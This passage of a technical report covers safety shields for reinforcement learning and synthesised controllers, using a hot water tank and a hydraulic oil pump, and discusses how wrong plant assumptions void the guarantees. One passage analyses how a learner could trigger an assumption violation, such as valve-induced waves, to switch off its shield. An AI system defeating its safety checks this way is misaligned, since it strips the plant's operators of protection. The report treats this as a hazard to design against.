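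A pre-shield lets the learner choose among the safe actions, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Koenighofer and colleagues note that versions of several common algorithms can do this. A post-shield works with any learner, including a finished controller that nobody can retrain.

A pre-shield that restricts only the choice of action can leave the learner with wrong estimates of future reward. Q-learning, an early reinforcement learning method, estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. After every step, it adjusts the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose rewards are negative because they represent energy costs, and all estimates start at zero. At 99 litres, the shield never allows "open", so the estimate for this action stays at zero and remains the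 highest. Updates that use this estimate make the learner overrate a nearly full tank. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) avoids this by taking the highest estimate over the allowed actions only.

When a post-shield blocks an unsafe action, it needs a rule for choosing the replacement. A valve with two settings leaves no choice, but a pump with ten speeds may have several safe alternatives. Pranger and Könighofer leave the decision to the user and suggest using a fixed action, the lowest-risk action, or the safe action that the learner rates highest. A fixed action does not suit every plant. For example, closing the valve is the wrong emergency action for a tank at 1 litre. Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

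The learner also needs a rule for updating its estimate of the action that the shield replaced. Suppose it chooses "close" one second after the valve opened, and the shield keeps the valve open. The reward that follows belongs to "open", and Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting it to that action. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options for "close":

- The learner assigns it a penalty. It can then learn that closing is unsafe in this state without ever violating the hold time.
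- The learner assigns it the same reward as "open". It then has no reason to avoid "close", which is harmless as long as the shield is there to replace it.

Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. With the second option, the final policy may well include unsafe choices, and a penalty makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Leaving the estimate for "close" unchanged is also risky. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the problem for shields that improve during training and may let unsafe actions through at first. If such an action once brought a high reward, the learner can get stuck proposing it even though the shield now blocks it every time. Updating the proposed action's estimate as if the plant had carried out that action solves this problem.

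Penalties for replaced actions are common. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) reports that their size often depends on the squared distance between the proposed action and the safe one, and that they change what the learner is optimising. For the tank, the best policy stays the same if the learner receives the valve count, because it can then choose the safe action itself and never incur the penalty. Without the count, the learner may avoid closing the valve even when closing it is safe and would save energy.

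In another of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, penalties did hinder learning. A simulated robot had to visit two regions of a grid without hitting walls or another moving robot. Only the learner that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the shortest route. The learners that received penalties or submitted a single action found longer routes.

### Minimum interference

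Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first is correctness, which means that the specification can be violated only after the plant behaves in a way that the abstraction excludes. The proof also shows that the shield never runs out of safe actions, because every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the game in that region.

The second property is minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if that action could endanger safety. If the shield blocks "open" at 94 litres, then in the game the plant can force a violation after this action using only behaviour the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an imaginary plant in which everything the abstraction allows has a nonzero probability. In this plant, opening the valve at 94 litres would carry a risk of violation that no later action could remove.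 The abstraction and the readings so far fit the imaginary plant as well as the real one, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety.

The proof assumes that the plant has the Markov property and that the abstraction covers all its behaviour. "Minimum" is therefore relative to the abstraction. If the real tank's inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres is safe, since three seconds add at most 4.5 litres. The shield still blocks it because the abstraction allows inflows of up to 2 litres a second. A narrower flow range would give the learner more freedom, but someone would have to show that it is correct.

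Minimum interference also means the shield adds no comfort margin. It lets the learner run the tank at 2 litres all day if this saves energy. An engineer who wants a reserve for a burst pipe or a large family has to write it into the specification as a tighter level limit.

### The experiment

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated tank whose energy use depended on its state and had several local minima. Such minima can trap a learner, because any small change from them uses more energy even though a better way of running the tank exists. Alshiekh and colleagues used a post-shield, which took less than a second to compute on an ordinary desktop computer. They trained Q-learning and SARSA learners for 1,000 episodes, each with and without the shield, and did not penalise the shielded learners when the shield replaced their actions. SARSA is closely related to Q-learning,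 but updates its estimates with the action it actually takes next instead of the best-rated one.

All four learners reached an optimal policy, and the shielded ones needed far fewer episodes, probably because they did not have to discover by trial and error which actions lead to violations. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that shields can also slow learning, because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps in learning the task.

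Alshiekh and colleagues do not report how often the unshielded learners broke a limit during training. Waga and colleagues later trained a more modern learner on their simulated version of the tank 30 times, for 500,000 steps each. Without a shield, it broke a limit in an average of 1,884 training episodes per run, which on a real tank would have meant overflows, dry runs and a worn valve. The best controller from each run then broke practically no limits in 30 test episodes, so for this tank the shield was useful mainly during training.

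Both experiments used simulated tanks that conformed to the abstraction. They are good evidence that a shield need not prevent a learner from finding the best policy, but they do not test whether people can write a correct abstraction for a real tank.

Pranger and Könighofer write that researchers have studied shielding widely in theory but rarely applied it. They say this is partly because the tools for computing shields did not connect to the Python libraries that most people use for reinforcement learning. Their library, TempestPy, connects them. The user supplies a plant model, a safety property, a risk threshold and a function that translates sensor readings into states of the model. For the tank, this function would round the level to whole litres and look up the valve count. TempestPy generates the plant model automatically only for its own practice environments.

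## A synthesised controller for a hydraulic oil pump

Cassez and colleagues studied an oil pump in 2009. The German company HYDAC supplied the pump, along with figures for its limits, demand and the size of the fluctuations. The controller is synthesised rather than learned, but its task resembles that of the hot water tank.

The pump delivers 2.2 litres of oil a second into an accumulator, from which a machine draws its oil. The accumulator is a vessel that also holds a fixed amount of gas, so adding oil raises the pressure. The oil volume *v*, in litres, must satisfy G(4.9 ≤ *v* ≤ 25.1), and the pump must hold each state, on or off, for at least two seconds. Within these limits the average volume should be as low as possible, because high pressure uses more energy and wears out the machine.

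The machine repeats the same 20-second cycle:

| Seconds | 0–2 | 2–4 | 4–8 | 8–10 | 10–12 | 12–14 | 14–16 | 16–18 | 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (litres a second) | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

Whenever the machine draws oil, the true rate can differ from the rate in the table by up to 0.1 litres a second. A cycle therefore uses 14.2 litres, plus or minus 1 litre. From second 10 to second 12 the machine draws oil faster than the pump can deliver it, so the accumulator needs a reserve before then.

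### A game that lasts one cycle

Cassez and colleagues compute a strategy for a single cycle and choose the cycle's end condition so that the controller can repeat the strategy forever. They use UPPAAL-TIGA, an extension of UPPAAL that solves games with clocks. Time advances in steps of one second or half a second, and volumes are in tenths of a litre. The controller measures the volume once, at the start of the cycle, and then follows a fixed list of switching times.

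Measuring only once creates a modelling problem, because UPPAAL-TIGA lets a strategy depend on everything in the game's state. If the state contained the true volume, the strategy could react to fluctuations that the real controller does not measure. The state therefore contains only the volume expected without fluctuations, and the game checks the fluctuations separately. By second 12, for example, the machine has drawn oil for six seconds, so the true volume may be 0.6 litres above or below the expected one. The controller loses if any volume in that range is below 5 or above 25 litres.

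The end condition uses a margin *m* of between 0.1 and 0.4 litres. Cassez and colleagues look for an interval from V₁ to V₂ such that, from every starting volume in it and whatever the fluctuations, the controller can

- keep the volume between 5 and 25 litres for the whole cycle, and
- finish the cycle with a volume between V₁ + *m* and V₂ − *m*.

Since the final volume lies inside the starting interval, the controller also has a strategy for the next cycle and every cycle after that. A 20-second game is therefore enough to handle a limit that must hold forever. The margin *m* leaves room for sensor and timing errors, which the game does not model. If these errors push the final volume out of its target range by no more than *m*, it is still a valid starting volume.

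With half-second steps and a margin of 0.4, the starting interval is 5.1 to 8.9 litres, so the final volume must be between 5.5 and 8.5. Fluctuations can shift it by 1 litre either way, so the controller has to aim for an expected final volume between 6.5 and 7.5.

Many intervals would work, so the method picks the one with the lowest worst-case average volume, which is the average over a cycle that starts at the least favourable volume in the interval. The finished controller is a table that divides the starting volumes into 14 ranges and gives the switching times for each.

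The width of the interval has three parts. Fluctuations spread the final volume over 2 litres, and the margins add 2*m*. The rest comes from the time step. In one second the pump delivers 2.2 litres, so with one-second steps the controller can change the expected final volume only in jumps of 2.2 litres. With volumes in tenths of a litre, the range it aims for must span 2.1 litres to be sure of containing a value it can reach. With half-second steps, 1 litre is enough. These sums match the intervals that UPPAAL-TIGA found:

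| Time step | Margin (litres) | Calculated width (litres) | Interval found (litres) | Worst-case average (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.4 | 2 + 0.8 + 2.1 = 4.9 | 5.1 to 10.0 | 8.45 |
| 1 second | 0.1 | 2 + 0.2 + 2.1 = 4.3 | 5.1 to 9.4 | 8.20 |
| ½ second | 0.4 | 2 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 3.8 | 5.1 to 8.9 | 8.05 |
| ½ second | 0.1 | 2 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 3.2 | 5.1 to 8.3 | 7.95 |

### A second check in continuous time

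A strategy that wins this game could still fail on the real pump because, unlike the tank's abstraction, the pump's game leaves out some of what the real plant can do. *Timed Controller Synthesis*, by Cassez, Larsen and colleagues, explains that dividing time into steps changes what both the plant and the controller can do, so winning the game proves nothing about the continuous system.

They therefore checked the strategies with PHAVer, a program that calculates which volumes a system can reach in continuous time. Their model included the fluctuations in demand and errors of up to 0.01 seconds in each switching time and 0.06 litres in the measured volume. The volume error has to exceed 0.05 litres because the controller rounds to tenths of a litre. A true volume of 5.65 litres may be read as 5.6 or 5.7, so the strategies for both readings have to work.

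The controller with half-second steps and a margin of 0.4 passed, with all 14 strategies keeping the volume within its limits and returning it to the starting interval. The game's limits were stricter than the real ones, so the controller was safe even though the volume could fall to 4.97 litres, below the game's minimum of 5, and could end anywhere from 5.35 to 8.69, a wider range than the game's target of 5.5 to 8.5.

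Adding up the possible errors could not have replaced this check. Switching 0.01 seconds early or late changes the volume by 0.022 litres, so four switches can change it by 0.088 litres. The sensor error brings the total to 0.148 litres, which is more than the 0.1-litre margin added to the lower limit in the game.

The verified controller does not cover the accumulator's specified initial volume of 10 litres, which is above its 8.9-litre limit. A special first cycle would fix this. If the pump runs from second 6 to second 11, it delivers 11 litres, and the accumulator holds between 5.8 and 7.8 litres at the end of the cycle. The proof also assumes that the machine's demand always changes exactly on schedule. Cassez and colleagues leave deviations from that schedule to future work.

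### The two controllers it had to beat

HYDAC had already considered two other controllers. The simpler one, a two-point controller, starts the pump when the volume falls to a floor and stops it when the volume reaches a ceiling. Cassez and colleagues found that the floor has to be 5.76 litres. At peak demand, the machine can draw 2.6 litres a second for two seconds while the pump delivers 2.2 litres a second, so the volume can fall by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 litres with the pump running. Adding this drop and the 0.06-litre sensor error to the 4.9-litre minimum gives 5.76 litres. The ceiling, 25.04 litres, allows only for the sensor error, because the volume stops rising as soon as the pump stops.

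The company's own controller is a 400-line program. It records the volume every 10 milliseconds and uses the record of one cycle to calculate the switching times for the next. If the pressure leaves a preset range, the two-point controller takes over. HYDAC's engineers saw no unsafe behaviour in simulations but could not prove that the program was safe. Cassez and colleagues could not prove it either, because a PHAVer model would need at least 2,000 discrete states just to store the measurements from one cycle.

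They did check a simplified version. Without fluctuations, the program settles into running the pump from 2.16 to 4.16 seconds, from 9.05 to 11.42 seconds and from 13.96 to 16.04 seconds. If these times are kept fixed and fluctuations are added, the oil volume can go outside its limits after four cycles.

In each cycle, the pump runs for 6.45 seconds and delivers 14.19 litres, but the machine may draw up to 15.2 litres. The accumulator can therefore lose about a litre per cycle, which a fixed schedule never makes up. If the accumulator starts at 10 litres, its reserve above the lower limit lasts about five cycles at that rate.

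The result is weak evidence against the company's program, because any fixed schedule would have this problem, whereas the program measures the volume and adjusts its times. Cassez and colleagues conclude that one cannot trust the program to keep the volume within its limits. Their conclusion is fair in that nobody has proved the program safe, but it may well be.

### What the simulations measured

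Cassez and colleagues then simulated each controller for 200 seconds, or ten cycles:

| Controller | Average volume (litres) | Proof that it respects the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-point | 13.45 | yes |
| HYDAC's program | 11.16 | no |
| Synthesised, ½-second steps, margin 0.4 | 7.64 | yes |
| Synthesised, ½-second steps, margin 0.1 | 7.44 | none reported |

The best synthesised controller kept the average oil volume 33% lower than the company's program did and 45% lower than the two-point controller did. However, its margin of 0.1 litres is smaller than the possible error of 0.148 litres, so it might not pass the continuous check. The controller that did pass is nearly as good, with average volumes 32% and 43% lower. These figures are for oil volume in a simulation and do not show how much energy or wear the controller would save on a real machine.

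The comparison also makes the two-point method look worse than it is. The limits don't require the pump to fill the accumulator to 25 litres. With an upper threshold of 11.2 litres and the same lower threshold, the volume would still take more than two seconds to move between them, so the controller would respect the hold time. Without fluctuations, the pump would start once a cycle and the average volume would be about 8.7 litres. That is lower than the average for the company's program, and the verified synthesised controller would improve on it by only about 12%.

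The simulation of HYDAC's program showed no violation. Even a simulation of the fixed schedule would almost certainly not have revealed the problem, because the fluctuations were drawn at random and mostly cancel out. If a new value was drawn for each two-second phase of demand, the volume after five cycles would typically be about 0.6 litres from its expected value. A violation requires a loss of about 5 litres, which would happen only if nearly every draw were close to the maximum.

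On a real machine, such a run of high demand may not be unlikely, because a leaking seal could raise the demand by 0.1 litres a second in every cycle. The fixed schedule would then fail within two minutes. PHAVer's calculation covers this case because it includes every pattern of demand within the permitted range and does not assume that the deviations are independent.

### Later work on the same pump

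Researchers have used the pump as a test case ever since. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2012) removed the time steps in *A "Hybrid" Approach for Synthesizing Optimal Controllers of Hybrid Systems*. They wrote the problem as a formula about real numbers, which states that for every starting volume between L and U, there are switching times that keep the volume within its limits and bring it back to between L and U, whatever the fluctuations. They then applied quantifier elimination, an algebraic procedure that turns such a formula into an equivalent one without "for every" or "there are". This gave the conditions L ≥ 5.1, U ≤ 24.9 and U − L ≥ 2.4.

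The minimum width of 2.4 litres consists of 2 litres for fluctuations and two margins of 0.2 litres each. Zhao and colleagues calculated the margin from the errors instead of trying several values. They allowed 0.06 litres for the sensor and 0.033 litres for each of the four switches, a total of 0.192 litres.

The best interval is 5.1 to 7.5 litres. For a starting volume of 6.5, the pump runs from second 3.08 to 5.08 and from 9.91 to 14.27. The formulas for these times amount to pumping as late as possible:

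- The first run starts at 2 + (*v*₀ − 5.1)/1.3 seconds, where *v*₀ is the starting volume. At the highest possible demand, the volume would just have fallen to 5.1 litres by then.
- This run lasts two seconds, the minimum that the hold time allows.
- The second run starts just early enough to keep the volume from falling below 5.1 litres by the end of the peak.
- It stops when the expected final volume is 6.3 litres, the middle of the interval.

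This lowers the worst-case average from 7.95 to 7.53 litres. Allowing a third pump start lowers it to 7.35 litres, even though the two additional switches require a larger margin. Zhao and colleagues prove that a fourth start would not lower it further. Their strategies need no second check for errors caused by time steps.

Bacci, Bouyer and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal and Robust Controller Synthesis*, used energy timed automata. These are timed automata with an added quantity, here the oil volume, that rises or falls at a given rate in each state. The rates can be uncertain. The method also calculates how low the upper limit could be if the controller still has to run forever. In one version, the pump may run once in every two-second slot, and in the other only in every second slot:

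| Pump may run | Lowest possible upper limit (litres) | Worst-case average (litres) | Worst-case average without fluctuations in demand (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| in every slot | 7.16 | 6.15 | 5.43 |
| in every second slot | 9.10 | 7.24 | 6.12 |

These averages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues acknowledge that they relaxed the hold time, so their pump may run for less than two seconds. Their model also has no sensor or timing errors. They suggest reading the last column as the benefit of buying more precise equipment. For the company's program, they give an average of 11.60 litres and Zhao and colleagues give 11.56, but the original simulation data yield 11.16.

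Bacci and colleagues also mention a 2011 method that learned when to switch the pump and penalised violations heavily, but did not guarantee that none would occur. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) combines learning with a shield. The learned controller is trained to keep the volume low, and the shield prevents it from stopping the pump if the volume could fall below the lower limit before the hold time ends.

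To compute the shield, they divided the states into small cells, used simulations to estimate which cells each action can lead to, and solved the resulting safety game. With 280,000 cells this took about three minutes, but the cells were too coarse and the initial state came out as unsafe. With 1.1 million cells the initial state came out as safe, and the computation took between 32 minutes and 5 hours 23 minutes, depending on the number of simulations per cell.

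The shield relies on simulations, so Brorholt and colleagues can support its safety only with statistics. They found no violations in their test runs and calculated with 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe. If a run covered ten cycles, a machine running continuously would complete about 158,000 runs a year, and the bound would allow almost one violation a year.

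## Flow ranges and delays as assumptions, and what happens when they are wrong

The limits for the hot water tank and the oil pump are guaranteed to hold only if the plant behaves as assumed. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, write this as Ass → Gua, where Ass stands for the assumptions about the plant and Gua for the guarantees the controller must meet. Once an assumption fails, the implication is true regardless of what the controller does, so the controller satisfies the specification even if it floods the boiler room.

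*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) calls a plant "compatible" with a shield if it meets the assumptions in the shield's specification, and gives no safety guarantee for any other plant.

### What the engineer has to assume

Alshiekh and colleagues state the tank's flow ranges without giving an origin for them. For the oil pump, HYDAC supplied the figures. An engineer who starts from nothing has to find a number for each of these:

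| Assumption | Example for the tank | Where the number can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Flow ranges | An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second | Pipe size and the range of supply pressure, checked with a flow meter |
| Actuator delay | The valve moves as soon as it receives a command | The valve's data sheet, or timing the installed valve |
| Sensor error | The level reading is exact | A calibration certificate, with an allowance for drift |
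| Disturbances | The household draws at most 1 litre a second | The capacity of the outlet pipe, or metered demand |
| Starting state | The tank starts in the winning region | The first level reading and the stored time of the last valve movement |

Some of these sources are more reliable than others. A pipe's capacity is a physical maximum, whereas a year of meter readings shows only the highest flow drawn so far. A data sheet describes a new valve, but a worn one may be slower or leak.

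### How much error the tank can absorb

The following figures are this report's own arithmetic. Suppose the true inflow can reach 2.5 litres a second instead of the assumed 2. The shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres. Then 7.5 litres can flow in during the three seconds before the valve may close, so the tank can reach 100.5 litres and overflow. The correct threshold would be 91.5 litres.

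A smaller error may be enough. If the tank contains exactly 93 litres, it overflows once the inflow exceeds 2.33 litres a second. But if the software rounds readings down, "93" may stand for 93.9 litres, and the tank overflows at an inflow of only 2.04 litres a second.

An unmodelled delay has a similar effect. Suppose the tank contains 97 litres and the valve has been open for more than three seconds. The shield allows one more second, which can bring the level to 99, and then closes the valve. If the valve takes a second to react, another 2 litres flow in and the tank overflows.

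Allowing for this delay restricts the controller more than one might expect. If the delay can be anything from zero to one second, two commands three seconds apart may keep the valve open for anywhere from two to four seconds. To protect the valve, the commands have to be at least four seconds apart, and a four-second gap can keep it open for five. The valve may then open only at 99 − 10 = 89 litres or less, and close only at 1 + 5 = 6 litres or more.

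Other bounds leave no room for error. If the outflow may reach 1.1 litres a second while the inflow may be only 1, the tank can lose 0.1 litres a second even with the valve open. At that rate, a tank holding 99 litres runs dry in 16.5 minutes, and no controller can prevent it. Similarly, if a closed valve leaks even slightly and nobody draws any water, the tank eventually overflows whatever the controller does.

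| Bound | Assumed (litres a second) | Changed to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest inflow | 2 | 2.5 | The valve may open at 91.5 litres or less |
| Largest inflow | 2 | 32 | The valve may open at 3 litres or less |
| Smallest inflow, valve open | 1 | 0.9 | No controller |
| Largest outflow | 1 | 1.1 | No controller |
| Inflow, valve closed | 0 | any leak | No controller |

The guarantee does not hold if the assumed bounds are too narrow, but widening them too far can make it impossible to find a controller. An engineer who is unsure of the largest inflow can assume a value sixteen times as large and still get a controller, although a poor one. Measurement time is better spent on the smallest inflow and the largest outflow.

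A coarse abstraction makes wide bounds even more restrictive. With an inflow of up to 2.5 litres per second, a level rounded down to whole litres can rise by 3 in one second. For example, a rise from 95.5 to 98 is recorded as a rise from 95 to 98. Because the model omits fractions, it has to allow a rise of 3 every second, so the computed threshold is 90 litres instead of 91.5.

Shields that allow a small risk also depend on assumed probabilities. With the probabilities that Waga and colleagues gave the tank, opening the valve at 94 litres carried a risk of 1.6%. If the larger inflow has a probability of 70% instead of 50%, the risk rises to 4.3%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with models in which the probabilities are uncertain and an adversary chooses their actual values.

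### Limits on total demand

At 1.1 litres a second, a household would take 16 and a half minutes to empty the tank and would draw almost 1,100 litres. Few households would use that much at once, so an engineer can replace the bound on momentary outflow with a limit on total outflow over a period.

Suppose the household can draw up to 1.5 litres a second, but never more than 60 litres in any 60 seconds. An open valve lets in at least 60 litres in the same time. In the worst case, the household uses its whole allowance in 40 seconds while only 40 litres flow in, so the level falls by 20 litres. The household can then draw nothing for 20 seconds, and the level recovers. If the valve has just closed, the tank also loses three seconds of inflow, or 3 litres. The valve may therefore close only at 1 + 20 + 3 = 24 litres or more, instead of 4.

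The specification is realizable again, but the range of tank levels the controller can use shrinks by 20 litres. This reserve is needed only when the household has its full allowance left. A shield that recorded recent draws could let the valve close at a lower level after a heavy draw, but the tank would need a flow meter on its outlet, and the automaton would have to store up to a minute of readings, which would multiply its states.

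The new assumption is also harder to defend than one about a pipe's capacity, because it is about people's habits. A restrictor that caps the outflow at 1 litre a second would make the assumption unnecessary, if the household can accept the slower flow.

### When the plant leaves the abstraction

In the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins as soon as the plant makes a move that the abstraction excludes. This rule seems to favour the controller, but the alternatives are worse. If an excluded move, such as a rise of 3 litres in one second, counted as a loss for the controller, the plant could make that move at any time and every state would be losing. If the game continued from the new level, the abstraction would exclude nothing, and the plant could add 100 litres in one second.

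If an excluded move occurs on a real plant, the game enters the paradise state, where the controller has already won. Every action from there leads back to the same state, so the shield allows every action from then on. The valve also loses its protection, although its hold time does not depend on the flows. A single faulty reading, such as a jump from 50 to 60 litres in a second, is enough to cause this. The learner can then move the valve every second or fill the tank until it overflows, and nothing in the construction raises an alarm.

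Bloem and colleagues describe the same effect with an imaginary flight control system, synthesised on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the system may stop serving all planes, because violating the assumption makes Ass → Gua true regardless of what the system does. Ignoring one plane or responding to all of them slightly later would be far better, but the formula does not favour either response over stopping service.

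They also warn that a controller can make an assumption fail on purpose. A coach who promises to win a match provided that none of his players gets injured can keep the promise by injuring one. The tank's controller cannot do this in the game, because the abstraction allows the level to stay the same whatever the valve does. In the real tank, however, opening the valve might make waves that the sensor reads as a sudden rise of 3 litres. That would switch off the shield, and a learner that saves energy without the shield would have an incentive to open the valve again.

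The stricter formula introduced for flow limits, ¬(*a* U (*a* ∧ ¬*r*)), prevents the controller from breaking a limit first and making the assumption fail later. The controller can still do anything after the assumption has failed. Bloem and colleagues explain that synthesis for GR(1), a fragment of LTL for which synthesis is comparatively fast, treats safety assumptions and guarantees the same way.

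### Monitors and fallback actions

The abstraction can also serve as a monitor, because its error state can trigger an alarm and a fallback action chosen in advance. Here is what happens if the inflow is 2.5 litres a second, nobody draws water, and the software rounds readings down:

| Seconds after opening | True level | Reading | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0 | 93 | no alarm |
| 1 | 95.5 | 95 | no alarm, since a rise of 2 is allowed |
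| 2 | 98.0 | 98 | alarm, since the reading rose by 3 |
| 3 | 100.5 | – | too late |

The alarm comes one second before the overflow. If the fallback is to close the valve at once, the level stops at 98 litres, but the valve has been open for only two seconds of its three-second hold time. If the fallback keeps the valve open for the full hold time, the tank overflows. The engineer has to decide beforehand which limit the fallback may break, and for a water tank it should probably be the hold time. A monitor that used unrounded readings would raise the alarm a second earlier.

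Bloem and colleagues describe a method that hands control to a human operator instead. It alerts the operator only if the plant's behaviour follows a strategy that could force a violation, and it does so a minimum number of steps before a failure could happen. This would suit the tank that loses 0.1 litres a second and takes many minutes to run dry, but it would be useless against an overflow that takes three seconds.

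A monitor can also miss the failure. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 50 litres. The abstraction allows the level to stay the same with the valve open or closed, so the stuck reading never contradicts it. If the learner leaves the valve open while nobody draws water, an inflow of 2 litres a second fills the tank in 25 seconds, and neither the shield nor the monitor reacts. Detecting this requires a second, independent sensor, such as a float switch near the top. No device can detect the violation of a liveness assumption, such as "the household eventually stops drawing water".

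After an alarm, the shield should not stay in the paradise state. Bloem and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to add recovery transitions that return the controller to normal operation if the plant starts to meet its assumptions again. For the tank, the software could look up the current level and valve count in the game. If the valve has closed at 98 litres, that state is in the winning region and the guarantee applies again. This works only if the excess has not already pushed the tank into a losing state.

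The engineer can also plan for occasional violations. A *k*-resilient controller keeps its guarantees if at most *k* violations of the safety assumptions occur between sufficiently long periods without any. For the tank, suppose that the level rises by 3 litres instead of 2 in at most one second of each opening. The valve may then open at 99 − (2 + 2 + 3) = 92 litres or less. This threshold is 2 litres higher than the 90 litres required if the level could rise by 3 litres every second.

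*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes software that repairs the specification while the system runs. When the plant violates an assumption, the software uses a form of logical rule learning to revise the specification and produces a readable explanation of which assumptions or guarantees it weakened and why. Weakening an assumption is harmless as long as a controller still exists. Weakening a guarantee can be unsafe in an industrial plant, because limits on pressure or level come from the equipment and don't change with the plant's behavior. An engineer would have to mark such limits as fixed.

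### Computing the missing assumption

If a specification is unrealizable, an algorithm can search for an assumption that would make it realizable. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) want a weak assumption, one that excludes as little plant behaviour as possible. They also require that some plant can satisfy it whatever the controller does. This rules out assumptions that the controller can break, such as assuming that flow stays within a pump's rating when the controller sets the pump's speed.

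One of their examples shows why a weak assumption is better. A system must eventually grant every request, but it must not give a grant in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. This is impossible if someone sends cancel signals forever. Assuming that nobody ever cancels would solve the problem, but the resulting system would ignore the cancel signal.

There is not always a single weakest assumption. In another example, the controller succeeds if it keeps its output on until signal 1 arrives, or off until signal 2 arrives. Assuming that signal 1 will arrive is enough, and so is assuming that signal 2 will. Assuming only that one of them will arrive is not enough, because the controller must set its output without information about which one it will be.

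The result is better for safety properties. Chatterjee and colleagues first find all game states from which the controller and the plant could cooperate to avoid a violation forever. The assumption forbids every plant move that leaves this set. They prove that this is the unique smallest safety assumption that makes the safety part of the specification realizable without forbidding any harmless behaviour, and an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time. For liveness, their method assumes that the plant makes certain moves infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

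For the tank with an outflow of up to 1.1 litres a second, the safety method produces the weakest assumption of its kind, but a disappointing one, because it only restates the level limits as a requirement on the plant. A cooperative plant can hold the level constant anywhere from 1 to 99 litres, so the method forbids only the moves that take the level out of this range. It therefore assumes that the household stops drawing water when the tank is nearly empty and that the inflow stops when the tank is nearly full.

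The assumption that nothing flows into a full tank or out of an empty one is useful mainly for deciding which parts to buy. It would be true if the tank had a mechanical float valve to stop the inflow when it is full and a low-level cut-off on the outlet to stop the draw when it is empty.

Other methods start from the plant's winning strategy. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) analyses this strategy and proposes assumptions that exclude it. For the tank, the strategy is to draw 1.1 litres a second while 1 flows in, and a natural assumption would be that the outflow never exceeds the inflow while the valve is open. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) removes unnecessary assumptions during the search and obtains consistently shorter lists on common benchmarks.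 *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) also studies assumptions that do not depend on the controller's output, which for a plant would be about things like demand or mains pressure.

All of these algorithms look for assumptions sufficient for a controller to exist, but none of them checks whether those assumptions are true of the plant. It is tempting to accept an assumption because the software then finally returns a controller.

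### Controllers that depend on properties of the plant

If someone fits a wider inlet pipe to the tank, the usual method has to build and solve the whole game again. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into two stages. The first stage computes a universal controller from the formula, without a plant model. For each state of the safety automaton and each command, this controller contains a condition on the plant, called a prophecy. A plant satisfies the prophecy if, after that command, some controller could keep the specification true forever. The second stage checks the prophecies against a model of the plant and keeps only the commands whose prophecies hold.

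The tank's specification has six safe states and two commands, so there are twelve prophecies, one for each pair of state and command. No plant satisfies the four prophecies for commands that would break a hold. The prophecy for "open" after the valve has been closed for three seconds is roughly that the inflow during the next three seconds fits into the tank and that the controller can stay safe afterwards. At 93 litres, a tank with an inflow of up to 2 litres a second satisfies this prophecy, but one with an inflow of up to 2.5 does not. The universal controller doesn't contain the number 93, so a new pipe requires checking the prophecies again but not changing the universal controller.

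Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that the method finds a correct controller whenever one exists for the plant, and that the prophecies exclude no correct controller. If the method fails, the violated prophecies show which property of the plant caused the failure. In theory it is no faster than the standard method, since both take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula and linear in the size of the plant model. It saves time when the prophecies are simple, because the software can often check them without exploring the whole plant.

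In tests on a simulated robot that had to avoid walls and a second robot, the standard method soon became impractically slow as the grid grew, while the running time of the program UNICON grew much more slowly. UNICON did best on a formula that restricted only the first three steps, because the prophecies then extend only three steps ahead. On 68 problems from a synthesis competition, where the plant models were small, the two methods took similar times. A tank model with 100 levels is also small, so the gain there would come from reusing the controller.

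The exact prophecies are large automata that are hard to read. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with short formulas learned from example plants. The formulas are in computation tree logic (CTL), which can state what happens in all possible futures or in at least one. In the paper's main example, a controller assigns tasks to two processors and must never give a task to a busy one. From a single example plant, the program UCLEARN learned that a processor may receive a task if its busy signal is off.

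They then tried a plant that switches on the busy signal only when a processor is already overloaded. The learned condition was true in this plant, but the controller built from it was wrong. UCLEARN therefore checks each finished controller against the model of the new plant and learns new conditions if the check fails. Here the new conditions referred to a possible overload in the next step instead of the busy signal. This check ensures that the result is correct, and the learned conditions only speed up the search for a controller that passes.

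On the robot grids, UCLEARN was more than ten times as fast as UNICON and the standard method, although it had learned its conditions from one grid of size 2. On a task in which the controller had to grant or cancel requests within three steps, it was up to eight times as fast as the standard method. The experiments in both papers measured computing time on plants whose models were exact by construction. If a tank's model assumes an inflow of at most 2 litres a second but the real inflow reaches 2.5, both programs would allow the valve to open at 93 litres.

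## Learning the missing dynamics from data

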